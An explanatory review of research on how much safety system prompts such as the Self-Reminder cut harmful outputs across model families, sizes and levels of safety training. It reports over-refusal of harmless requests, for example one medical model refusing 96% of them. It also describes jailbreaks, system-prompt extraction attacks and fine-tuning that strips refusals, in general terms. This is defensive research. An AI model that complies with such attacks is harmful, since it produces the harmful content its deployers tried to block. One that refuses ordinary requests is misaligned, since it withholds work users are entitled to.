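# How the benefit of safety prompts varies with model family, size and prior safety training

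## What a safety prompt is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and some users ask them for harmful text, like a phishing email or a false rumour about a bank. Developers have several ways to make a model refuse. The simplest is a safety prompt, a written instruction to avoid harmful output that is added to the model's input. Its benefit depends heavily on the model, and researchers disagree about why.

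Safety prompts usually sit in the system prompt, which is text that the deployer (whoever runs the service) places before the conversation and that the model is meant to treat as standing instructions. Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, a guide for companies that build on OpenAI's models, describes a safety prompt as a system message that adds "explicit boundaries and refusal guidance". One example from Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* is "You must not generate content that may be harmful to someone physically or emotionally". A chat template, which is a fixed format, joins the system prompt, user message and reply into the single text that the model reads.

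### The Self-Reminder

Much of the research uses one standard safety prompt, the Self-Reminder, which puts a reminder to be responsible both before and after the user's request. Xie, Yi and colleagues introduced it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023). Their version opens with "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and asks for a responsible answer to the request. It then repeats the reminder after the request, this time starting with "Remember".

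Later researchers have adapted the wording to other models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested models as the controllers of a simulated hospital robot. They put the opening at the start of the system prompt and the closing reminder at the end of the user's turn, and replaced "ChatGPT" with "AI" so the text would suit any model.

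Xie and colleagues designed the Self-Reminder to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Nearly all the jailbreaks they collected told ChatGPT to play a character exempt from the usual rules. They reasoned that if ChatGPT could follow an instruction to play such a character, it could also follow an instruction, wrapped around the user's prompt, to behave responsibly. The name comes from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue people set themselves to keep to an intended behaviour.

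The test set combined 58 jailbreaks with 10 harmful instructions to make 580 requests. Half of the instructions asked for misinformation and half for things like blackmail letters and malicious code. The Self-Reminder cut the share of requests that succeeded against ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) from 67.21% to 19.34%. Success rates also fell, by very different amounts, for GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2 and Vicuna, an open model whose makers had put little effort into safety. Either half of the reminder worked less well alone than both together, and the opening half was more effective than the closing half. The reminder barely changed ChatGPT's scores on twelve ordinary language tasks, except for a drop of about four points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

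Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that succeeded against undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, which affects any comparison between the four models. This selection partly explains ChatGPT's high starting rate, and the other three models faced attacks chosen for their success against ChatGPT.

### What training changes and what a prompt changes

Most chat models have already learned to refuse harmful requests before anyone adds a safety prompt. This prior safety training uses fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the training affects every conversation.

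Later training can weaken a model's safety training. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning five models on harmful examples cut the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Harmless data can weaken refusal too. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that models often refuse far less after fine-tuning on data from a specialist field. It also draws on a 2024 finding that deleting one particular structure from a model's weights produces a lasting loss of refusal. A model's family name is therefore a poor guide to its prior safety training, since a fine-tuned version may have lost much of what the original learned.

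A safety prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested two explanations of how this affects the model internally. Models might be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones until the prompt helps them, or they might be able to tell but fail to refuse until the prompt makes refusal more likely. The researchers wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, matched in length and paired by verb. They ran the questions through eight open chat models with about 7 billion weights each and recorded each model's internal state just before it began to answer.

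The harmful and harmless questions already fell into largely separate regions without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. Instead, the prompt shifted both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal. This fits the second explanation and also accounts for the side effect of harmless questions moving towards refusal. Zheng and colleagues then tuned the numerical form of a prompt to push harmful questions further along that direction and harmless ones back. Averaged over their models, compliance on a separate set of harmful requests fell from 10.3% with Llama-2's official safety prompt to 1.4% with the tuned version. This is better evidence than the pictures alone, although the tuned prompt is no longer an instruction that a person could read.

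Newer work also finds that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. *HARC* (2026) measured an internal direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that the two diverge in some layers. The same structure appeared in five model families. A model may therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *HARC* hypothesises that jailbreaks succeed by exploiting this gap.

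A safety prompt adds almost no overhead. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 87 extra tokens (words or parts of words) and no extra memory for the Self-Reminder, though elsewhere they put the overhead below 50 tokens. A deployer can also rewrite or delete the prompt in a minute, and can use one on a rented model without access to its weights.

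The same research often covers two other defences. An input filter, often a small separate classifier model, blocks harmful requests before the main model answers. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model further on jailbreaks so that it learns to refuse them. Like any fine-tuning, it requires access to the weights. Microsoft recommends combining safety prompts with filters because hostile users can bypass a prompt.

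### Counting unsafe answers

All these experiments measure the unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. When the requests are jailbreaks, researchers call it the attack success rate. To measure a safety prompt's benefit, they compare the model's rate with the prompt to its baseline rate on the same requests without it.

A low unsafe rate means little by itself, because a model can achieve it by refusing every request. Careful studies therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions into a harmless one of similar form and gave both sets to every model. With the Self-Reminder, one small medical model's refusal rate on the harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

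Measuring a safety prompt's effect requires judging whether each answer is unsafe. The simplest method is a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". Zheng and colleagues used one for harmless questions. They found it unreliable for harmful questions, because models refuse in many ways and sometimes comply after an initial refusal, so they used Llama Guard for those, a classifier that Meta trained to label answers as safe or unsafe. Nakao and Takemoto used another language model, GPT-5.4, and spot-checked 45 answers by hand.

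Xie, Yi and colleagues combined two automatic checks and read the answers themselves wherever the checks disagreed. Their *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”* reports how accurate the checks were on 200 hand-labelled answers with the reminder and 200 without. The checks agreed about nine times in ten, and when they agreed they were right 98% to 99% of the time. Each check alone was right 91% to 97% of the time.

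Xu and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human experts on a benchmark of 300 labelled items. The attack success rate measured with Llama Guard differed from the human figure by 8.33 percentage points. A panel of several language-model judges came within 0.34 points but cost much more to run. Llama Guard's error is larger than some of the benefits that studies report for safety prompts.

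Suppose a judge misses a share m of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is p, the measured rate is then

f + (1 − m − f) × p

If a judge misses a share m of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured drop between baseline and safety prompt is the true drop multiplied by (1 − m − f). False alarms also keep the measured rate of unsafe answers at f or above, so even a perfect safety prompt appears to leave some unsafe answers. These calculations assume that the judge makes the same errors with and without the prompt, and there is reason to doubt that. Xie and colleagues noticed that the Self-Reminder made ChatGPT talk more about its responsibilities. A keyword rule could easily mistake such talk for a refusal, which would make the prompt look better than it is.

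### Three ways to state the benefit

Here, p0 is the unsafe rate without the safety prompt and p1 is the rate with it. Studies calculate the benefit from p0 and p1 in one of three ways.

- The absolute reduction is p0 − p1, in percentage points.
- The relative reduction is (p0 − p1) / p0, the share of the baseline's unsafe answers that the prompt removes.
- The odds ratio is [p0 / (1 − p0)] / [p1 / (1 − p1)], the odds of an unsafe answer without the prompt divided by the odds with it.

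The absolute reduction is how many fewer harmful answers a deployer can expect per hundred harmful requests. It cannot exceed p0, so it is always small for a model that is already fairly safe. The relative reduction divides the absolute reduction by p0, so a fall from 4% to 2% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 45%. Xu and colleagues report it as "defense success rate". It is undefined when p0 is zero, and when p0 is small, a few answers can change it a lot.

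Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 means the prompt made no difference, and a value above 1 means it helped. Statisticians like the measure because it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. However, few people have a feel for odds, and the ratio breaks down when p1 is exactly zero unless the researcher adds a small correction.

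None of these formulas can correct for a floor effect, in which a benefit cannot show because the baseline unsafe rate is already near zero. Llama-2-chat, which had extensive safety training, complied with none of Zheng and colleagues' 100 harmful questions, with or without any of three safety prompts. The prompts raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to as much as 21%, but the test could not have shown a safety benefit to weigh against those extra refusals. Codellama-instruct, another model with heavy safety training, went from complying with 4% of the same harmful questions to 1% or 0%, a difference of only three or four questions.

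Harder requests raise a model's baseline, which leaves more room for a safety prompt to lower it. Against the jailbreaks of Xie and colleagues, a larger version of Llama-2-chat had a baseline of 14.17%, which fell to 4.97% with the Self-Reminder. Floor effects therefore depend on the requests as well as the model, and two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions about whether a prompt helps it. Nakao and Takemoto avoided floor effects by giving the Self-Reminder only to the 17 of 72 models whose baseline exceeded 80%, but their results don't show how the prompt would have changed the safer models.

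Studies disagree partly because they use different requests, judges and formulas. They also disagree about which models benefit from a safety prompt, and there are three views. The first is that small or weakly safety-trained models benefit most, because they give more unsafe answers to begin with. The second is that a safety prompt can only strengthen a tendency to refuse that safety training has already created, so models without that tendency benefit little. The third is that the benefit differs by model or family, and neither size nor training is enough to predict it.

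## The case that weakly trained models gain most

According to the first view, a model that already refuses every harmful request has nothing to gain from a safety prompt. At the other extreme, a model trained to follow instructions but never to refuse writes a phishing email when asked, because nothing in its training discouraged it. A safety prompt is one more instruction, and the model has learned to follow instructions, so on this view a deployer can get it to refuse by telling it to.

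Research on what happens inside models gives the argument some support. Zheng and colleagues found that chat models largely separate harmful from harmless questions even without a safety prompt. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 can show awareness of harm in its reasoning and then comply anyway. If a model already recognizes harm and only fails to refuse, one sentence asking it to refuse might be enough.

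The view makes a prediction that researchers can check. Suppose a safety prompt removes the same share r of every model's unsafe answers. With a baseline unsafe rate of p0, the absolute reduction is then

r × p0

and the benefit rises in a straight line with the baseline. The weak step is the assumption that r stays the same. If r shrinks as prior safety training gets weaker, the least safe models may gain very little.

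### SimpleSafetyTests

The best-known early evidence comes from *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), a suite of 100 English prompts that almost any chat model should refuse. It has twenty prompts for each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are commands.

The study tested the prompts on 15 models: 11 open models with between 3 and 40 billion weights, and four closed models available only through a company's service. Each model answered every prompt once without a system prompt and once with a safety prompt, which produced 3,000 answers. Three trained annotators labelled every answer and all agreed on 92% of them. Human labelling avoids most of the problems with automatic judges, but the annotators also counted answers too vague to help anyone as not unsafe,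 which makes the weakest models look safer than they are.

With the safety prompt, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 25% to 16%. It fell by 12 percentage points for the open models and 2.5 for the closed ones. The table shows the ten models for which Vidgen and colleagues report results both with and without the prompt. Each model answered 100 prompts.

| Model | Weights | Unsafe without prompt | Unsafe with prompt |
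|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | undisclosed | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 1% | 0% |
| Falcon | 40 billion | 1% | 0% |
| Jurassic-2 Ultra | undisclosed | 2% | 2% |
| Command | undisclosed | 10% | 1% |
| Zephyr-β | 7 billion | 36% | 17% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 46% | 10% |
| Wizard-Mega | 13 billion | 50% | 15% |
| Dolly v2 | 12 billion | 69% | 73% |

(Vidgen and colleagues give Mistral's baseline as 46% in their text and 49% in their table of results.)

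Most of these results fit the prediction. Models with baselines near zero had little room to improve. Among the closed models, the prompt removed ten unsafe answers, nine of them from Command, which had the highest baseline.

Wizard-Mega is the most persuasive case. Its developer removed refusals from the training data, which steered the model away from refusing, yet its unsafe rate fell by 35 points with the safety prompt. Mistral and Zephyr-β also improved a lot, but Vidgen and colleagues point out that the safety prompt was Mistral's own and that Zephyr is derived from Mistral. Wizard-Mega is derived from Llama, so a match between prompt and model cannot explain its gain.

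Dolly v2, an early instruction-following model from Databricks, is the clear exception. The four extra unsafe answers in 100 could easily be chance, but the lack of improvement is harder to explain that way. If the prompt had removed the same share of unsafe answers as it did for Wizard-Mega, Dolly's rate would have dropped to about 21%.

The other five models also gained less than their baselines would suggest. Without the prompt, StableLM, Vicuna, Flan-T5, Open Assistant and an earlier Zephyr gave 153 unsafe answers in 500, or 31%, and Open Assistant's own rate was 60%. Vidgen and colleagues counted 608 unsafe answers across the whole experiment, which leaves about 120 for these five with the prompt, an average fall of six or seven points.

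The study's design may have limited how much some models benefited from the safety prompt. Vidgen and colleagues marked the prompt with the same plain text label for every model, because some may never have learned to treat a system prompt as a separate instruction. They also tested only one wording of the prompt and did not measure over-refusal.

### Mistral's own test, and eight models of equal size

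The prompt's wording came from *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the report that introduced the French company Mistral's first model. The prompt opens with "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. Mistral had fine-tuned the chat version on public instruction data and called it a "simple and preliminary demonstration". The company stated in its documentation that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

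Jiang and colleagues tested Mistral on 175 unsafe prompts with the safety prompt in place, and it declined all of them. They give no figure without the safety prompt, so the result doesn't show how much it contributed. The result also did not carry over to SimpleSafetyTests, where Mistral gave ten unsafe answers in 100 with the same safety prompt.

The safety prompts did lower the chat model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten. The model scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and 6.38 with Llama 2's longer official safety prompt. When asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task, Mistral answered correctly with its prompt on, while Llama 2 refused with its own prompt and answered correctly without it.

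Zheng and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the prediction. Their eight models all had about 7 billion weights, so size cannot explain the differences between them. The next table shows their results with Llama 2's official safety prompt, in order of baseline.

| Model | Complied with harmful questions: no prompt → prompt | Refused harmless questions: no prompt → prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
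| Codellama-instruct | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| Mistral-instruct v0.2 | 27% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| Orca-2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% |
| Mistral-instruct v0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67% → 12% | 0% → 2% |

The absolute reduction rises almost steadily with the baseline up to OpenChat-3.5-1210, which improved by 55 points. It then levels off, and the two models with the highest baselines kept more of their unsafe answers than the others. Refusals of harmless questions increased most in Llama-2-chat and Codellama-instruct, the two models with extensive safety training. The other six models refused at most 9% of harmless questions with any of the three safety prompts that Zheng and colleagues tried.

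The wording of the safety prompt made a large difference for some weakly trained models. Mistral-instruct v0.1 complied with 20% of harmful questions under Llama 2's full prompt, 31% under Mistral's own prompt and 55% under a shortened version of Llama 2's. For Orca-2, all three prompts brought the rate down to 2% or 3%. A deployer who uses a safety prompt in place of safety training therefore depends on having picked the right wording for that model.

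### Small open models in 2025 and 2026

These results are old for this field, but some small open models still have high unsafe rates. In *SafeTune*, d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 137 harmful requests to four models with 0.8 to 1.5 billion weights. They used no system prompt and collected three answers to each request. An automatic classifier counted an answer as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person asking.

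Models of similar size can start from very different baselines. Of the 137 prompts, Qwen3.5 0.8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.5%, Gemma 3 1B to 54.0%, Llama 3.2 1B to 7.3% and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 5.8%. The share of individual answers that were harmful ranged from 2.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 46.7% for Qwen.

SafeTune automatically searches for a safer configuration. It combines settings, such as the randomness of the output and the penalty for repeated words, with one of three short system prompts, the shortest of which is "You are a safe assistant." An evolutionary algorithm keeps the combinations that produce fewer harmful and more relevant answers, then recombines and alters them over 15 rounds. d'Aloisio and colleagues ran it only on Qwen3.5 0.8B, the worst of the four models, and separately for two requests, one about a fake banking website and one about making bullets.

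The search reduced harmful answers and increased relevance for both requests, and the effects were large and statistically significant. In the banking example, the original model declined but then outlined how such websites work. The tuned model declined and suggested other ways to deal with the jealousy the user had described.

The experiment cannot show how much of this the system prompt achieved. The comparison model had no system prompt and used default settings, while every combination in the search had both a safety-minded system prompt and altered settings. When d'Aloisio and colleagues estimated which choices mattered most, the repetition setting ranked first, and the best combinations all encouraged repetition. That analysis compared three prompts with each other but not with having no prompt. SafeTune therefore confirms that some small models have plenty of room to improve, but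 it offers only weak evidence that system prompts improve them.

Other recent tests isolate the prompt's effect better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) applied the Self-Reminder to two open models under jailbreaks. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 10% for Mistral-7B and from 45% to 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models had nearly equal baselines and both improved by 40 points, as the view predicts. However, each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so a ten-point change represents two answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their rule-based judge has defects.

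Small models working as agents, which use tools such as web search to carry out tasks, fit the prediction less well. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), open models with 3 to 7 billion weights refused fewer harmful requests once they could retrieve information. On some tests they refused less often than versions whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. A safety prompt raised refusals only moderately, despite the room for improvement. The researchers suspect that instructions such as "search the web" push the model towards finishing the task rather than judging it.

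### Can a prompt supply what training left out?

The strongest version of the view is that a safety prompt works even on a model with no habit of refusing. The Dolphin models are a good test because their makers fine-tuned them specifically to ignore safety. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to restore refusal in four of them by editing their weights. Their method runs harmful and harmless instructions through a model, takes the average difference between its internal states in the two cases, and writes that difference permanently into the weights.

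The Dolphin models showed little refusal signal, so the researchers took their measurements with a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests. They then removed the prompt and tested the edited model. For a Dolphin model with 3 billion weights, the edit raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 50.0% to 86.0%. When they took the measurements without the prompt, the same edit lowered the share to 33.6%. Two of the other three models also got worse when the measurements were taken without the prompt, while an 8-billion-weight model improved either way.

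A written instruction can thus bring out a usable refusal signal in a model that someone trained to comply. The evidence is indirect, since these scores come from edited models run without a safety prompt. The cause is also unclear. Abu Shairah and colleagues write in one place that the prompt introduces a signal that would otherwise be absent, and in another that uncensored models keep a hidden one. If the signal is left over from earlier safety training, the prompt revives that training rather than replacing it.

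Even where a prompt does make a model refuse, it may not help the model refuse the right requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied this with 13 models and 72 system prompts. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer raises an alarm. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

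d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, while

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

measures its reluctance to refuse. Prompts that emphasised refusal lowered c in all 13 models compared with prompts that emphasised answering. Their effect on d′ was much smaller and less consistent. The models themselves differed enormously in d′, from 0.98 for a 70-billion-weight Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 3.02 for Google's Gemma-4-31B, on the same 850 requests.

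These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many safe requests each model would refuse under a safety prompt. If a prompt made both models refuse 90% of unsafe requests and d′ stayed fixed, Gemma would also refuse about 4% of the safe requests and the Llama model about 62%. The safe requests in this test were designed to look alarming, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, a model that separates safe from unsafe requests poorly could gain a lot of safety from a prompt and become nearly useless for sensitive topics. That did not happen to the weakly trained models in Zheng and colleagues' study, perhaps because the harmless questions there were much easier to recognise as harmless.

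### The floor under strong models

Most of the evidence for this view comes from plain harmful requests, which strong models nearly always refuse. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured unsafe rates of 2.5% to 5.5% for three commercial models on two standard sets of such requests. Two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights were unsafe 54% to 58% of the time. Latif and colleagues did not test a safety prompt on these models, but given these baselines, one could lower the unsafe rate by at most 5.5 points for a commercial model and by more than 50 for either small one.

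Some small models also comply with very few harmful requests. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B complied with two of 300 plain harmful requests and Llama 3.2 3B with ten. Presenting the same requests in six other ways produced no significant change in harmful compliance for either model.

Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe answers out of 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, but its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would give none about one time in twenty. If a safety prompt eliminated those failures, SimpleSafetyTests could not show the improvement, because the count was already zero.

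A low rate of unsafe responses in chat does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *SayDo* (2026) compared what six current models said an imagined robot should do with what they did when controlling a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the hazardous action in 2% of cases in chat and 80% in the simulator. Kimi K3, another open model, went from 12% to 80%. The closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. Judged by chat alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would seem to have little to gain from a safety prompt, but its rate in the simulator leaves as much room for improvement as that of any model in SimpleSafetyTests.

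Studies with harder tests have found that safety prompts do affect capable models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so the harm appeared only when a model combined them. Adding a system prompt instruction to consider the combined information made all three models tested substantially safer, but had mixed effects on legitimate requests. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested agents and found that GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use ranged from 16% to 73% depending on the system prompt.

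The prediction that benefit rises with the baseline can still hold given these findings, provided that the baseline is defined for a model and a set of requests together. The claim that weakly trained models gain most is less well supported, since a strongly trained model can have a high baseline on a hard enough test. There is also direct evidence against it. In jailbreak tests by Xu and colleagues, the Self-Reminder protected Llama better than Mistral, and they attributed this to Mistral's weaker safety training.

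## The case that safety prompts need existing safety training

Xu and colleagues' explanation for Mistral's result follows from a broader argument that a safety prompt can only bring out behaviour a model has already learned in training, because the prompt does not change the model's weights. The Self-Reminder is an instruction to answer responsibly, but it does not list which requests to refuse. The model must have learned in training both to recognise those requests and to refuse them. If its training never connected responsibility with refusal, it may treat the reminder as a request for a courteous tone and write the phishing email politely.

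The share r of unsafe answers that a prompt removes would then shrink as prior safety training gets weaker, while the baseline rate of unsafe answers, p0, rises. The benefit, r × p0, would be small for well-trained models because p0 is near zero, small for untrained models because r is near zero, and largest somewhere in between.

### Early comparisons

*Raccoon* (2024), a benchmark of attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, gives an early statement of this view. It tested defensive instructions added to the prompt. For one version of GPT-3.5, the instructions cut the attacks' worst-case success rate from about 84% to 26% for single attacks and from 88% to 54% for combined ones. Other versions of GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro improved little, and two open models hardly at all. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had trained the more responsive version more heavily for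 safety. They based this guess on the same improvement it was meant to explain, so it adds little evidence for the view.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2's chat version with Vicuna, which had far less safety training. Both models have about 7 billion weights. The table shows the attack success rate for three kinds of jailbreak.

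| Attack | Vicuna: no defence | Vicuna: Self-Reminder | Llama 2: no defence | Llama 2: Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated suffix, tuned to each request | 95% | 94% | 38% | 0% |
| Machine-generated suffix, reused across requests | 90% | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Automatically rewritten jailbreak text | 91% | 88% | 12% | 0% |

The reminder stopped every attack on Llama 2 but barely affected two of the three attacks on Vicuna. On the third, the reused suffix, Vicuna improved by 31 points. Llama 2 could not have improved that much on the rewritten text, where its baseline was only 12%. Two models are also too few to separate the effect of safety training from that of their other differences.

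### Fifty-nine small models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* They collected 59 open models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion weights, and added two models with 12 and 14 billion weights for comparison. To measure the Self-Reminder, they sent 70 harmful questions in 14 categories, both plainly and through ten kinds of jailbreak, and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers.

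Without any defence, six model families were robust: Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3, MiniCPM and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each family as a whole complied with fewer than 30% of plain harmful questions, while most models in the other nine families complied with around half or more.

Averaged over all 59 models, the Self-Reminder lowered the success rate of any one attack by at most 16%, but its effect varied widely between families. In the robust families and the two larger models, it cut the attack success rate by 14% to 46% of its original value. In the other families it did little, and for MobileLLaMA the researchers report a slight increase. That increase comes from the larger of the two MobileLLaMA models, whose average rose by about three points, while the smaller model's average fell by about five.

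Wang, He and colleagues then read the answers and found three types of response to the reminder, which they linked to a model's level of "security awareness".

- **Recognises the harm and refuses.** Qwen and Gemma models tended to do this. In one example, an attack made Qwen2.5-1.5B open its answer with "Sure", but the model then identified the request as malicious and changed course.
- **Recognises the harm and still complies.** H2O-Danube2-1.8B-Chat showed signs of knowing that it should answer safely, then produced harmful content.
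- **Does not recognise the harm.** Dolly and MobileLLaMA answered much as they did without the reminder.

*HARC* hypothesises that a model's internal signal of harm may persist while it writes its answer, even after an attack has bypassed the refusal that should have come at the start. This could account for the first two types. A persisting signal would let Qwen recover halfway through its answer. If training had tied the signal only loosely to refusal, the model would continue answering, as H2O-Danube2 did.

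Wang, He and colleagues conclude that reminders are "only as effective as" the safety awareness a small model already has. They say providers of models without that awareness should build in stronger safety first. In three weak models, adversarial fine-tuning cut attack success far more than the reminder did.

Their evidence is partly circular, because they judged a model's awareness partly from its response to the reminder, then used awareness to explain that response. The split between robust and weak families avoids this problem because it comes from tests without the reminder, but it is only a coarse guide to how much the reminder helps. Fox-1-1.6B is outside the robust group, yet its average attack success rate fell from 40% to 20%, a larger proportional drop than in any robust family. Qwen1.5-1.8B belongs to a robust family, but its rate fell only from 61% to 59%.

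Both results are less surprising given how often the models complied with plain harmful questions without the reminder, which was 24% of the time for Fox and 53% for Qwen1.5-1.8B. For these two models, that compliance rate is a better guide to the reminder's benefit than model family, which fits the view that safety prompts need existing safety training. PhoneLM-0.5B is harder to reconcile with that view. It complied with 56% of plain questions, but the reminder still cut the success rate of the five attacks that use a model's internal workings from 46% to 26%.

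### The same model before and after losing some of its refusals

Model families differ in size, age and general ability as well as safety training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of safety training. A cleaner test compares two versions of one model that differ in a single stage of training. The 59 models include three such pairs. In each, the developer fine-tuned the first version on example conversations, then made the second by adding direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. Wang, He and colleagues found that this extra stage usually made models easier to attack, and suggest that it rewarded helpfulness at the expense of refusal.

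If the reminder depends on the model's existing tendency to refuse, it should work less well on the second version. The table averages the researchers' results for each model over plain questions and the ten jailbreaks.

| Model | Success without reminder | Success with reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B, fine-tuned | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| MiniCPM-2B, with the extra stage | 62% | 56% | 10% |
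| H2O-Danube-1.8B, fine-tuned | 55% | 48% | 12% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B, with the extra stage | 64% | 62% | 4% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B, fine-tuned | 57% | 39% | 32% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B, with the extra stage | 65% | 58% | 11% |

In all three pairs, the version with the higher baseline gained about a third as much as the other in relative terms, and also gained less in absolute terms. Size is the same within each pair, so it cannot explain the difference. Three pairs from two developers are a small sample, but this is the study's most direct support for the view.

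Robust models may benefit more from the reminder partly because it disrupts jailbreaks, not because it makes the models refuse more. Five of the ten jailbreaks use machine-generated text that an attacker tunes to a particular model. If the attacker tuned the text without the reminder, adding the reminder could break the jailbreak simply by changing the input. Each model would then return to its unsafe rate on plain questions, which is low for robust models and high for weak ones, so the reminder would seem to help robust models more.

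Plain questions don't have this problem. On them, the reminder cut the average unsafe rate from about 20% to 15% in the robust families, and from about 58% to 52% in the weak families, excluding the two PhoneLM models. The relative reduction was about 23% for the robust models and 11% for the weak ones, which still favours the view that safety prompts need existing safety training. However, the absolute reduction was slightly larger in the weak models, at nearly seven points compared with nearly five.

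### The hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto looked at the least safe models in a more dangerous setting. Their simulated robot could move around a patient's room, pick up objects, switch machines on and off and change computer records. The harmful instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another's medication. An automatic judge recorded a violation whenever a response breached at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The average violation rate across the 72 models was 54.4%, and the Claude family had the lowest rate, at 13.5%.

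In the 17 models with baseline violation rates above 80%, the Self-Reminder lowered the average rate from 90.1% to 84.6%. Fifteen of the 17 improved, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reminder removed only about 6% of the violations. With the reminder, the models' rates ranged from 71.9% to 97.4%. A medical version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters improved the most, by 13 points. Gemma-3-1B got worse by 3.3 points and Phi-4-mini by 0.7.

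Nakao and Takemoto explain the small effect as the 59-model study does. They write that prompts rely on a model's "existing safety-relevant representations" and that models with fundamentally weak safety training cannot benefit much. They recommend changing the model itself through safety fine-tuning or adversarial training.

The reminder generally had little effect on over-refusal, which rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The exception was medgemma-4b-it, the small medical model. Its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make a hospital robot useless.

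The same model must also have kept a violation rate of at least 71.9% on the harmful instructions, since none of the 17 models went lower. This combination is strange because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly make models more willing to refuse, and a model that had only become more willing to refuse would have turned down most of the harmful instructions as well. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the judge used different scales for harmful and harmless instructions. Whatever the cause, medgemma-4b-it had learned some form of refusal, and the reminder triggered it on harmless requests.

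### What the robot study can and cannot support

The robot study's support for the view that better-trained models gain more from a reminder is weakened because it gave the reminder only to models that were among the worst. The results would have been the same if the reminder did little for any robot controller, however well trained. Testing the reminder on the models with violation rates between 20% and 80% would have distinguished between the two explanations.

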